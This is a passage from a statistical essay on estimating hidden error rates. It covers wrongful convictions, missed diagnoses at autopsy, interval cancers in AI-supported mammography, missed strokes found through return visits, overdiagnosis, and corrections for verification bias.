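where b is Burton's share of the state's cases. Suppose that she handled 20% of them, that the 11.6% figure is right for her cases and that her alterations caused half of those errors. The rate in other analysts' cases would be 5.8%, and the statewide rate would be (0.2 × 11.6%) + (0.8 × 5.8%), or 7.0%. The study would have correctly measured the error rate in Burton's cases but overstated Virginia's.

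The 2012 data allow a weak test of this possibility. If altered blood typing caused many of the errors, blood typing should have implicated an unusually large share of the men whom DNA later excluded. In the researchers' model, the odds of a DNA result supporting innocence were 2.5 times as high when blood typing had implicated the defendant. This fits the allegations, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 8.4, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

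Honest testing could also produce this pattern. Based on Roman and colleagues' blood-group frequencies, two random people share a group about 38% of the time. Innocent suspects whose group didn't match would often have gone free before trial, so coincidental matches would be more common than chance among the innocent people who were convicted.

### Cassell's calculation

Cassell uses separate estimates of the error rate for trials and guilty pleas. For trials, he starts with Risinger, who found 11 DNA exonerations among capital rape-murder cases of the 1980s. Risinger estimated an error rate of at least 3.3% and gave 5% as a generous likely maximum. Cassell subtracts the 3.3% from the 5% because police would now test the DNA before trial, which leaves 1.7%.

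He then estimates that only about a quarter of violent crimes carry a realistic risk of convicting the wrong person. In most assaults, for example, the victim knows the attacker or police arrest someone at the scene. A quarter of 1.7% is about 0.4%.

For guilty pleas, Cassell adopts a formula by Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan:

error rate among pleas = error rate at trial × (wrongful pleas / wrongful trial convictions) × (trials / pleas)

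Allen and Laudan assumed that 5% of trial convictions were wrongful and that 16% of all convictions followed trials. They took the ratio of wrongful pleas to wrongful trial convictions, 9 to 191, from a collection of exonerations. This gave an error rate of 0.045% among pleas and 0.84% overall. Cassell's inputs give 0.031% overall, and his published range is from half to twice that.

The ratio of 9 wrongful guilty pleas to 191 wrongful trial convictions is far too low if wrongful pleas are harder to discover, as Harris County's drug cases suggest. But correcting it would not by itself bring Cassell's estimate close to the higher ones. Suppose that 5% of convictions follow trials and that the trial error rate is 0.43%. With the original ratio, the overall rate is about 0.02%. If innocent people who plead guilty are 100 times less likely to be exonerated than those convicted at trial, the ratio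 becomes 900 to 191, and the overall rate rises only to 0.12%.

Cassell's trial error rate is the larger problem. It leaves out errors that DNA would now prevent, which makes sense for rape-murders, where the attacker usually leaves DNA. But Cassell also applies it to robbery and assault, where DNA often can't identify anyone. With those errors included, the rate would be a quarter of 5%, or 1.25%, about three times the rate he uses.

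Cassell's one-in-four figure also makes little allowance for false accusations by people who know the defendant. His definition of a wrongful conviction includes crimes that never happened, yet he lists date rape among the cases in which a "wrong person" conviction is not realistically possible. If the accuser invented the assault, the defendant is innocent even though nobody disputes his identity.

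Cassell can reply that the one-in-four figure is a rough balance. He accepts that some cases between acquaintances produce wrongful convictions, but points out that many cases between strangers, such as bar fights in front of witnesses, don't. He is also right that an error rate for capital rape-murders shouldn't be applied to ordinary assaults. His calculation is more useful as an argument against doing that than as an estimate of the true rate.

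### Innocence claims in North Carolina

During the period that Thomas studied, people convicted of almost any felony in North Carolina could apply to the state's Innocence Inquiry Commission. The commission helped clear Henry McCollum, an intellectually disabled man who, after a five-hour interrogation in 1983, signed a confession to a child's rape and murder. The child's body was found in a field, and DNA on a cigarette butt found nearby matched a serial rapist who lived beside the field. McCollum had spent 31 years in prison by the time he was cleared.

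From 2007 to 2016 the commission closed 1,946 claims, and 10 of the claimants were exonerated. About 160,000 people convicted of felonies were in the state's prisons at some point in those years. If the commission found every innocent prisoner, the error rate was 10 in 160,000, or 0.006%. If every claim was genuine and every innocent prisoner applied, it was 1,946 in 160,000, or 1.2%. Thomas considers 0.125% to 0.5% likely, which would be 200 to 800 of the 160,000.

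He treats 1.2% as a defensible upper limit because he thinks guilty applicants almost certainly outnumber innocent prisoners who never applied. This assumption is the most open to doubt. If 20% of the claims were genuine, 389 innocent people applied, and if those 389 were only a tenth of all innocent prisoners, the total would be 3,890, or 2.4%, twice his upper limit.

Innocent prisoners had a strong reason to apply because they could gain both release and compensation for their years in prison, which supports Thomas's upper limit. Guilty prisoners had a reason to apply too. But people with short sentences, little education or no remaining evidence might see no point in applying, and Thomas expects few applications from felons who were never sent to prison. His upper limit is therefore more plausible for people serving long sentences than for everyone convicted of a felony.

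### Asking prisoners

Loeffler, Hyatt and Ridgeway used an anonymous survey to ask people entering Pennsylvania prisons about their convictions, so their estimate did not depend on anyone filing an application. They estimated that 6% of the convictions were wrongful, ranging from 2% for drunk driving to 40% for rape.

Estimates based on prisoners' claims of innocence can be too high, because guilty prisoners may lie or may sincerely believe that what they did was not a crime. Even a small rate of false claims would have a large effect. If every innocent prisoner and 3% of guilty prisoners claimed innocence, a 6% rate of claims would imply a true wrongful conviction rate of 3.1%. If 6% of guilty prisoners claimed innocence, the true rate would be zero.

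Prisoners had one less reason to lie because an anonymous answer could not win their release. The low figure for drunk driving also suggests that they did not deny guilt indiscriminately. Shame or disagreement about consent could still inflate the 40% figure for rape, which is more than three times the Virginia estimate. The Virginia result doesn't show how much of the 40% is false, because the two figures come from different states, periods and kinds of case, and DNA can't settle disputes about consent. The survey is most useful as evidence that most prisoners, when asked in private, do not claim to be innocent.

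### Which differences are real

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Paviour counts 13 people exonerated through Burton's samples. If only exonerations counted as errors, as in the study of death sentences, the unweighted Virginia rate would be at most 13 in 231, or 5.6%, instead of 12.6%. The choice of denominator also matters. North Carolina's commission received 2,005 claims in all, which is 1.25% of the 160,000 prisoners but 0.5% of the roughly 400,000 people convicted of felonies.

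Another part of the disagreement reflects a real difference in the crimes each estimate covers. Murder and rape make up about 2% of felony convictions. If courts were wrong in 11.6% of those and never wrong in any other case, the overall error rate would be 0.23%, well inside Thomas's range. His estimate and the Virginia estimate can therefore both be roughly right, although courts certainly make some mistakes in other cases, and murder and rape account for a larger share of prisoners than of felony convictions.

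The Virginia result can't refute Cassell's estimate for the present, because it counts only errors that DNA revealed, and police would probably catch most of those before trial today. The remaining disagreement is about how often courts convict innocent people when DNA evidence can't reveal the error. The Virginia samples provide little evidence about this, because only 23 of the 293 homicides without a sexual assault gave a usable result.

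Cassell's overall wrongful conviction rate of 0.031% implies a low rate even for murder and rape. By his figures, about 74% of arrests for violent crime are for aggravated assault, 20% for robbery, and 6% for murder and rape. If convictions have the same mix and courts never err in assault or robbery cases, the error rate for murder and rape can be at most about 0.5%. Yet the estimate for death sentences falls only from 4.1% to about 3.6% after removing the share of exonerations that came from DNA. Capital cases may be unusually prone to error, and police practice has improved since many of those trials, but both factors would have to make a very large difference for Cassell's figure to be right.

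## Missed diagnoses found at autopsy or in later illness

Virginia's stored swabs let scientists check convictions that nobody had questioned. Autopsies give doctors a similar check, because they can show which disease a patient had. But most patients survive, and most of those who die don't have an autopsy. For survivors, the usual sign of a missed diagnosis is later illness, as when a woman finds a tumor a year after a clear mammogram, or a patient sent home with dizziness comes back with a stroke.

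### The Goldman classes

Pathologists usually grade disagreements between a doctor's diagnosis and the autopsy on a scale named after the physician Lee Goldman, whose team introduced it in *The value of the autopsy in three medical eras* (1983). Versions of the scale differ slightly, so the table follows the wording in *Usefulness of Pathological Autopsy for Patients With Malignant Tumors*, a 2025 study.

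| Class | What the doctors missed | If they had known |
|---|---|---|
| I | A major diagnosis | Different treatment, and perhaps longer survival |
| II | A major diagnosis | Same treatment and same survival |
| III | A minor diagnosis related to the final illness but not to the cause of death | |
| IV | Any other minor diagnosis | |

A major diagnosis is the main underlying disease or the primary cause of death. Researchers call classes I and II together "major errors", and some also use a class V for complete agreement. *Clinicopathological diagnostic concordance among autopsied adults living with HIV*, a Brazilian study from 2026, gives an example of class I in which doctors blame a death on tuberculosis, but the autopsy finds histoplasmosis, a fungal infection they could have treated.

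The line between the first two classes is not always clear. In *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* (2002), an adviser to Shojania, Burton and McDonald described a patient whose doctors suspected cancer or HIV, but the autopsy found tuberculous meningitis. The right diagnosis would have changed the treatment but probably not the outcome, so the case fits neither definition. A second patient had a long history of lung infections, and his doctors took his last fever for another pneumonia. He actually had an infection of the heart, and missing it was a clear class I error because treatment would very likely have changed the outcome.

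Goldman's team graded 100 randomly chosen autopsies from each of 1960, 1970 and 1980 at one teaching hospital. In each year, about 10% revealed a class I error and another 12% a class II error.

### How often autopsies find a missed diagnosis

Error rates found at autopsy vary widely between hospitals. A 2003 review by Shojania's team combined 53 autopsy series from a 40-year period. The median share of autopsies that revealed a major error was 23.5%, with a range of 4.1% to 49.8%. For class I errors, the median was 9.0%, with a range of 0% to 20.7%.

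These series differed in decade, country, kind of patient (such as newborns or adults in intensive care), and the share of deaths that hospitals autopsied. The team used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each factor separately. This method predicts odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

The team's earlier version of the analysis, written for AHRQ, the US government's health-care research agency, shows the regression step by step. It starts with a general US hospital in 1980 that autopsied 44.3% of its deaths. The model's estimate was that each autopsy there had a 25.6% chance of revealing a major error, or odds of 0.344. The odds fell by 28% per decade, and by 12% for every 10-percentage-point increase in the autopsy rate.

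| Year | Deaths autopsied | Odds of a major error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 44.3% | 0.344 | 25.6% |
| 2000 | 44.3% | 0.344 × 0.72² = 0.178 | 15.1% |
| 2000 | 5% | 0.178 / 0.88^3.93 = 0.295 | 22.8% |
| 2000 | 100% | 0.178 × 0.88^5.57 = 0.088 | 8.0% |

The exponents count steps of 10 percentage points from the starting rate of 44.3%. A hospital that autopsied every death would not be selecting doubtful cases, so the last row estimates the share of all hospital deaths with a major missed diagnosis. The 2003 version gave 8.4% for a US hospital that autopsied every death and 24.4% for one that autopsied 5%. For class I errors, it gave 4.1% and 6.7%. Few hospitals autopsy nearly all deaths, so the lower figures depend on the trend among other hospitals continuing up to an autopsy rate of 100%.

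### Can doctors tell which autopsies will surprise them?

The 2003 estimates imply strong selection, with major errors about three times as common among autopsied deaths as among the rest. A hospital with a 5% autopsy rate would examine 50 of 1,000 deaths and find about 12 major errors, while autopsying all 1,000 would find 84. The other 950 deaths would therefore include 72 major errors, a rate of 7.6%, compared with about 24% among the autopsied deaths.

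Many doctors would expect this, since they ask for an autopsy when they are unsure. Shojania and colleagues report that their surgical advisers saw uncertainty as the main, if not the only, reason for requesting one. But doctors seem to be poor at predicting which autopsies will reveal surprises. In *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, Shojania, Burton and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors had little or no ability to tell beforehand whether an autopsy would reveal something important.

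They also compare three intensive care units. A British unit autopsied 8% of its deaths and found important missed diagnoses in 39% of those autopsies. A French unit autopsied 53% and found them in 32%, and a Belgian unit autopsied 93% and found them in 26%. The Belgian unit's autopsy rate was nearly twelve times the British unit's, but its rate of missed diagnoses was only a third lower. The units also differ in other ways, which could affect the comparison.

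The prediction studies don't rule out strong selection. Researchers can check a doctor's forecast only when an autopsy takes place, so these studies show that doctors can't rank the cases within the autopsied group, but not whether that group resembles other deaths. Selection can also depend on things other than a doctor's forecast. For example, when a patient dies soon after arriving, doctors have had little time for tests and the family may have more questions.

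Conclusions about whether diagnosis has improved depend on how strongly cases are selected for autopsy. *Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (2005), a meta-analysis, found little improvement since the 1960s. In the table above, the raw error rate hardly changes if a hospital's autopsy rate falls from 44.3% in 1980 to 5% in 2000 (25.6% against 22.8%), even though errors became much rarer at any given autopsy rate. AHRQ concluded that raw rates did not stay flat simply because medical progress and increasing selection canceled out, partly because doctors can't predict which autopsies will reveal surprises. For major errors, however, its regression suggests that the two effects could nearly cancel. The evidence is weaker for class I errors, where the effect of the autopsy rate was smaller and not statistically significant.

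### Recent series and falling autopsy rates

Later series fall within the older range. *Comparison of Clinical Diagnoses and Autopsy Findings* reviewed 334 autopsies from 2009 to 2014 at Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami and found class I errors in 33 of them (9.9%), almost the same rate Goldman's team found for 1960. The reviewers excluded patients who stayed less than a day, so the rate for all autopsies might differ. For cancer patients, *Usefulness of Pathological Autopsy for Patients With Malignant Tumors* cites earlier rates of major disagreement ranging from 16.6% to 59%.

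Some recent studies can't be added to this list because of how their cases were selected. Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong (2026), in *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, examined 51 South African autopsies, all of which had revealed a class I or class II error. Their study can therefore show which diseases doctors miss, but not how often they miss them. *Comparison of Ante-Mortem Clinical Diagnosis and Final Autopsy Diagnosis*, a study of Pretoria autopsies from 2013 to 2018, excluded deaths whose cause was still uncertain after the autopsy, which may well have been the hardest for the doctors to diagnose too.

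American hospitals once autopsied 40% to 50% of deaths. AHRQ reports that the rate for deaths outside the forensic system had fallen below 6% by 1994, when national data collection ended. By 2005, the autopsy rate for natural deaths was 10% or less in most parts of Britain, France and Australia. In a survey of Louisiana hospitals, 63% had performed no autopsies in a year. Khaba and colleagues describe a continuing global decline.

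### What autopsies can't show

Even if every death led to an autopsy, the results would not give a miss rate for all patients. Suppose two hospitals each find five missed aortic dissections (tears in the wall of the body's main artery) at autopsy. The first diagnosed 45 other dissections while the patients were alive, and the second diagnosed five. If nobody else had the condition, the first hospital missed 5 of 50 (10%) and the second missed 5 of 10 (50%), even though autopsies found the same number of missed cases at both.

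The calculation also requires data on patients who survived a missed diagnosis. AHRQ's reviewers searched for studies that combined autopsies with test results or follow-up of the living, and found suitable ones for only five conditions: heart attack, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), appendicitis, aortic dissection and tuberculosis.

These studies still exclude missed diagnoses among people who died without an autopsy. In one of them, doctors had diagnosed 77 aortic dissections during life and pathologists found six more, for an apparent sensitivity of 77/83, or 93%. The hospital autopsied about 14% of deaths. If those deaths were typical, the number of missed cases was 6/0.14, or 43. Shojania and colleagues thought this was too high because of selection. Their regression predicted major errors in 26% of autopsies at that hospital but in 10% if it had autopsied everyone, so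 they multiplied 43 by 10/26 to get about 16, which lowers the sensitivity to 82%.

The result depends heavily on the autopsy rate when that rate is low. For tuberculosis in San Francisco, the same correction lowered sensitivity from 96% to 83% if 7% of deaths led to an autopsy, but to 68% if only 3% did. (The abstract gives a lower limit of 42%, which is roughly what the calculation produces with no allowance for selection.) The correction also counts every diagnosis made during life as correct and leaves out missed cases in patients who went to other hospitals.

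### A discrepancy is not always a mistake

Calling these discrepancies "errors" can suggest that a doctor was careless. Some do occur because a doctor overlooked an obvious possibility or misread a test, but in other cases the disease looked like something else, or no available test could have found it. AHRQ's reviewers kept the word only because it is common in this field, and noted that nobody knows how many discrepancies there are of each kind. Shojania and colleagues later avoided the word.

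The Goldman class is also poor evidence of negligence, because it describes what the patient might have gained from the right diagnosis. *Concordance between clinical diagnoses and autopsies anatomopathological findings*, a 2024 hospital study, lists inconclusive results and unavailable tests among the reasons for class I discrepancies, so a careful doctor can have one. Missing an untreatable cancer is only a class II discrepancy, even if the doctor was careless. The class is still useful for deciding where better tests would save lives.

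Pathologists can also be wrong or disagree. AHRQ found that the main diagnosis remained uncertain in 1% to 5% of technically adequate autopsies, and in up to 40% of some types of cases, such as deaths around birth.

### Interval cancers

Screening programs can learn about their misses while patients are still alive. In breast screening, an interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, but radiologists overlooked them. Others were too small to see or had not yet formed, so a high interval cancer rate doesn't necessarily mean careless reading.

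The rate also depends on how often women attend screening. Suppose radiologists miss 100 cancers among 100,000 women, and 30 of these cause symptoms in the first year and 30 more in the second. A program that invites women every two years will record 60 interval cancers. A program with equally good radiologists that invites them every year will record 30, because the second screening will detect most of the others before they cause symptoms. Comparing programs fairly requires similar women and the same screening interval.

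The Swedish MASAI trial achieved this by assigning women at random. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared standard reading by two radiologists with a system in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the analysis covered 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard-reading group, and Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 months to two years. The researchers counted cancers that appeared between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

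| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI raised the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the two groups' rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the trial met its aim because the upper limit is below 1.20. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. This overstates the result, because the interval is also compatible with an 18% increase. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these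 numbers are small too.

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Most of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening, about 76, and only a little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Interval cancers can't show whether finding those extra cancers helped the women.

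### Return visits after a missed stroke

Emergency departments have no schedule of repeat tests, but many patients whose illness was missed come back. Dizziness usually comes from a harmless inner-ear problem, but it can be the only sign of a small stroke or of a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that often precedes a major stroke. If someone goes home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness and returns with a stroke four days later, the first diagnosis was probably wrong.

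Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018), in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*, turned this idea into a method for hospital and insurance records. An analyst can use it in two directions:

- **Looking back**, the analyst starts with patients admitted for stroke and counts how many had recently gone home from an emergency department with dizziness. This measures how often doctors miss strokes, among patients who are eventually admitted for one.
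- **Looking forward**, the analyst starts with patients sent home with dizziness and counts later strokes. This measures how often the reassuring diagnosis was wrong.

Some people who visit an emergency department for a harmless dizzy spell have an unrelated stroke soon afterward. The analyst therefore has to subtract the number of strokes expected by chance from the count of apparent missed diagnoses.

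Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, studied 187,188 stroke admissions in nine American states in 2009. In the 30 days before admission, the patients had been sent home from 28,248 emergency visits. Dizziness was the diagnosis in 1,036 of those visits (3.67%), compared with 1.53% of all emergency visits that end with the patient going home. At that rate, about 432 of the stroke patients' visits (28,248 × 1.53%) would have been for dizziness. The excess is 604, so roughly 58% of the dizziness visits look like missed strokes.

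This subtraction is only approximate. The 28,248 visits include 4,439 that were not ordinary, because doctors had already recognized a stroke or a similar problem. Leaving them out lowers the expected number to 364 and raises the excess to 672. But stroke patients are older than most emergency patients, and if dizziness is more common at their age, the expected number is too low.

The timing of the visits helps separate missed strokes from coincidences. Visits for dizziness and headache clustered in the few days before the stroke, and the risk of a major stroke is highest in the few days after a small one. Visits for back pain and abdominal pain, which are seldom related to strokes, were spread evenly over the 30 days and made up a smaller share of these visits than of ordinary emergency visits.

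Newman-Toker and colleagues counted 2,243 patients (1.2% of stroke admissions) sent home with dizziness or headache as probable missed strokes, and 23,809 (12.7%) sent home with any diagnosis unrelated to stroke as potential ones. Applied nationwide, these rates give an estimate of 15,000 to 165,000 missed strokes a year. These main estimates include visits that preceded a stroke by coincidence. Subtracting the dizziness and headache visits expected by chance leaves an excess equal to about 0.7% of stroke admissions. The true rate of missed strokes could still be higher than 1.2%, because some visits with other diagnoses also clustered before the stroke.

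### How the time window changes the answer

The length of follow-up matters in a look-forward study. In a hypothetical example, doctors send home 10,000 patients with dizziness, and two in every 10,000 similar patients have a stroke for unrelated reasons in any 10-day period.

| Days of follow-up | Stroke admissions | Expected by coincidence | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| 30 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
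| 90 | 46 | 18 | 28 |
| 360 | 100 | 72 | 28 |

The apparent number of missed strokes grows from 19 to 100 as follow-up gets longer, but it levels off at 28 once the expected strokes are subtracted. A seven-day window misses a third of those 28. A 360-day window includes them all, but its result depends heavily on the expected rate. If the true rate is 20% higher, because people with dizziness are less healthy than the comparison group, the excess after 360 days falls from 28 to 14, while the 30-day excess falls only from 24 to 23.

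Long studies are hard to interpret as measures of error because a later illness may not have been present at the first visit. *Increased Risk of Vascular Events in Emergency Room Patients Discharged Home* followed 1,118 people for three years after they were sent home with dizziness. Of these, 4.7% had a stroke or heart problem, compared with 1.8% of other emergency patients. Some of the early events may have been missed strokes. A stroke two years later is more likely to reflect older age, or unhealthy blood vessels that also made the person prone to dizziness.

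Even the best window counts only errors that led to visible harm. Liberman and Newman-Toker note that fewer than 20% of people with a small stroke or transient ischemic attack have a major stroke within 90 days. The 28 excess strokes in the example would then imply at least 140 missed diagnoses. Patients who die at home are also missing from admission records, and many others return to a different hospital. In a study of missed bleeding around the brain, 37% of the misdiagnosed patients did so. At that rate, a hospital that used only its own records would find about 18 of the 28 strokes.

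The method also needs many patients because such harm is rare. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend at least 50 to 100 harmful outcomes, which usually means 5,000 to 50,000 visits, far too many for judging a single doctor. The method works poorly for diseases such as diabetes, whose harms build up slowly and never cluster after the missed diagnosis. No one has validated it directly against cases where the truth was known. Johns Hopkins has since built a research tool with four ready-made pairs of symptoms and diseases, covering strokes and heart attacks.

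Re-examining patients finds many more errors than waiting for them to return. *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness*, from 2023, compared the emergency diagnosis of 662 patients with the diagnosis at a follow-up examination. When doctors had named a cause, they were wrong in 18.0% of cases. Most of these errors would never show up as a stroke admission, since many involved mistaking one less dangerous condition for another.

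More thorough testing may also reveal more strokes. According to *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness*, a 2026 review, strokes account for 3.2% to 5.5% of emergency visits for dizziness, but for 24% in studies that gave every patient an MRI. The patients in those studies may have been at higher risk, so we can't attribute the whole gap to missed strokes.

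### Overdiagnosis

Autopsies and return visits reveal diseases that doctors overlooked, but they seldom reveal unnecessary treatment, such as treatment prompted by a false positive. Shojania and colleagues note that doctors tend to treat nearly every patient whose CT scan suggests a blood clot in the lungs, without another test to confirm it. If there was no clot, the patient takes blood thinners and stays well, just as a correctly treated patient would.

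Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death, and it usually leads to treatment. A tumor may grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else first. The pathologist will correctly report cancer, so the detection counts as a success in a screening study. It is a true positive if the classifier's target is cancer, but a false positive if the target is cancer that will do harm.

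No later event can reveal the mistake in an individual case. Suppose surgeons remove identical-looking tumors from two women, one of whom would otherwise have died of hers. Both are healthy 10 years later, and both have reason to believe that screening saved them. To know which one was right, we would have to see how the disease progressed without treatment, and the operations made that impossible.

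Researchers can still estimate overdiagnosis for groups. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 200,000 women, half to screening and half to no screening. During the screening years, doctors diagnose 600 cancers in the first group and 450 in the second. Many of the 150 extra cancers would have caused symptoms later, so the trial follows everyone for another 15 years without screening. In that time, the second group has 100 more new cancers than the first. The remaining 50 are overdiagnosed, or 8% of the 600, but nobody can tell which 50 women had them. Ending the trial when screening stopped would have put the figure at 25%. Screening the second group afterward would make the estimate too low, because that group would then have overdiagnosed cancers too.

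The same reasoning applies to the 76 extra cancers in the MASAI trial. During screening and the following interval, about 420 cancers were found in the AI group and 355 in the other, although the groups were nearly equal in size and should have had similar numbers of women with cancer. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found later or that would never have caused harm.

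Harmless cancers alone could account for most of the improvement in sensitivity. If all 76 extra cancers were overdiagnosed and the AI group still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. Specificity would not have revealed the problem, because it covers only women without cancer. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. This is only slightly reassuring, because sensitivity for in-situ cancers could hardly rise, however many extra ones the software helped to find. They rarely cause symptoms, and only about seven in the AI group and four in the standard group appeared between screenings.

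## Reweighting the cases that were checked

Doctors order a biopsy more often after a positive screening test than after a negative one, so the biopsied patients include most of the sick people the test detected and few of those it missed. A study that uses only biopsied patients will overstate the test's sensitivity. It will also understate the test's specificity, because healthy people with negative results seldom have biopsies. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction for this verification bias that needs only the counts in a small table.

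Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test, and doctors then check some of them with a definitive one.

| Screening result | People | Checked | Checked and ill | Checked and well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 180 | 144 | 36 |
| Negative | 800 | 80 | 4 | 76 |

Among the checked people, the screening test was positive for 144 of 148 ill people, a sensitivity of 97%, and negative for 76 of 112 well people, a specificity of 68%. Begg and Greenes apply the illness rate among checked people to everyone with the same test result. Of the checked positives, 80% were ill, which implies 160 ill people among all 200 who tested positive. Of the checked negatives, 5% were ill, which implies 40 among all 800 who tested negative. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 160 of 200, or 80%, and the estimated specificity is 760 of 800, or 95%.

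The false discovery rate is 20% with or without the correction, because it concerns only people who tested positive.

### Where the formula comes from

Bayes' theorem expresses sensitivity in terms of how common each result is and how often people with that result are ill:

sensitivity = P(positive) × P(ill | positive) / [P(positive) × P(ill | positive) + P(negative) × P(ill | negative)]

The numerator is the share of people who are both ill and positive, and the denominator is the share who are ill. Everyone took the screening test, so P(positive) and P(negative) are known. The illness rate for each result is unknown, so the correction uses the rate among checked people with that result. This requires outcomes to be missing at random given the test result, meaning that checked and unchecked people with the same result are ill equally often. The example gives (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8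 × 0.05) = 0.16/0.20, or 80%. The formula for specificity replaces "ill" with "well" and swaps "positive" and "negative".

If doctors also consider age when deciding whom to check, the analyst can do the calculation within each age group and add up the resulting numbers of people.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the method to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 then had angiography, the invasive examination that settles the diagnosis. These were 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan and 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one. The correction changed the sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% and the specificity from 14.4% to 59.2%.

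Adjusting for whether patients were 60 or older made little difference (84.0% and 59.1%). A model without the missing-at-random assumption, in which the decision to check could depend on the disease itself, gave 71.2% and 64.4%.

### Weights, imputation and doubly robust estimates

Inverse probability weighting is another way to write the same correction. Doctors checked 180 of the 200 positives, so each checked positive counts as 200/180, or 1.11 people. They checked one negative in ten, so each checked negative counts as 10 people. The 144 ill positives become 160 and the four ill negatives become 40, as before. Weighting is more flexible than the original formula because the analyst can estimate each person's chance of being checked from many features, usually with logistic regression.

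Imputation fills in the missing outcomes instead. Each of the 20 unchecked positives counts as 0.8 of an ill person, which adds 16 to the 144 ill people observed among the positives. Each of the 720 unchecked negatives counts as 0.05, which adds 36 to the 4 observed among the negatives. Multiple imputation randomly draws an outcome, ill or not ill, for each unchecked person, repeats this many times and averages the results. The variation between repetitions shows how much uncertainty the missing outcomes add. Arifin and Yusof used 85 repetitions for the heart scans and got a sensitivity of 80.3%.

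Weighting and imputation agree exactly in the small example, but with many features they can diverge. Weighting needs a correct model of who gets checked, and imputation needs a correct model of who is ill. A doubly robust estimator uses both models and is consistent if either is right, meaning that its estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. It starts with the imputation model's prediction for everyone, then uses the checked cases to correct that model's errors:

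estimated number ill = sum of m over everyone + sum of (D − m)/π over checked people

Here m is a person's predicted chance of being ill, π is the predicted chance of being checked, and D is 1 if the check found illness and 0 if it didn't. The table applies the formula to the 800 people with negative results, of whom 40 are ill if the missing-at-random assumption holds.

| Predicted illness rate | Predicted share checked | Imputed number ill | Correction | Estimate |
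|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (right) | 10% (right) | 40 | 10 × (4 − 4) = 0 | 40 |
| 10% (wrong) | 10% (right) | 80 | 10 × (4 − 8) = −40 | 40 |
| 5% (right) | 20% (wrong) | 40 | 5 × (4 − 4) = 0 | 40 |
| 10% (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 80 | 5 × (4 − 8) = −20 | 60 |

Such crude mistakes are easy to notice in a table with two rows but much harder to see in a regression with 50 features, which is where a second model is useful. It does not help if doctors acted on something that neither model includes.

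### When the checks find few misses

In the example, the estimate of 40 missed cases comes from the four people the checks found. If the checks had found three, the corrected sensitivity would be 84%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) measured this instability by simulation. The simulation had 5,000 people, 10% of them ill. The test's true ranking score, which is the chance that it ranks a random ill person above a random well one, was 0.750. About 10% of people had a definitive check, mostly those with high test results. Over 2,000 repetitions, the correction was right on average, but the middle 95% of its estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. A study that checked everyone would be about as precise with only 100 people.

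Published studies have the same problem. In a 2004 study of a self-sampling test for cervical cancer, definitive examinations of 122 of the 435 participants found no cases that the test had missed, and the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. Confidence intervals are commonly computed by resampling the data, but this can't reveal the problem because resamples of data with no missed cases never contain one. By contrast, a heart-scan study that found 32 missed cases reported a sensitivity of 65%, and finding seven fewer would have raised it only to 68%.

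### Cases that nobody checks

No weight can correct for a kind of case that never gets checked, since its weight would be one divided by zero. Suppose 500 of the 800 people with negative results had no symptoms, and doctors checked none of them. All 80 checks were among the other 300. About 15 of those 300 (5%) are ill, but the records don't show how many of the 500 are. If none of the 500 is ill, the test's sensitivity is 160/175, or 91%. If 10% are, it is 160/225, or 71%.

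An analyst who ignored symptoms would give each checked negative a weight of 10, get 80% and see nothing wrong. An analyst who included symptoms would give each checked negative a weight of 300/80, or 3.75. The weights for all checked people would then add up to 500 instead of 1,000, a sign that the checked people don't represent the other half of the population.

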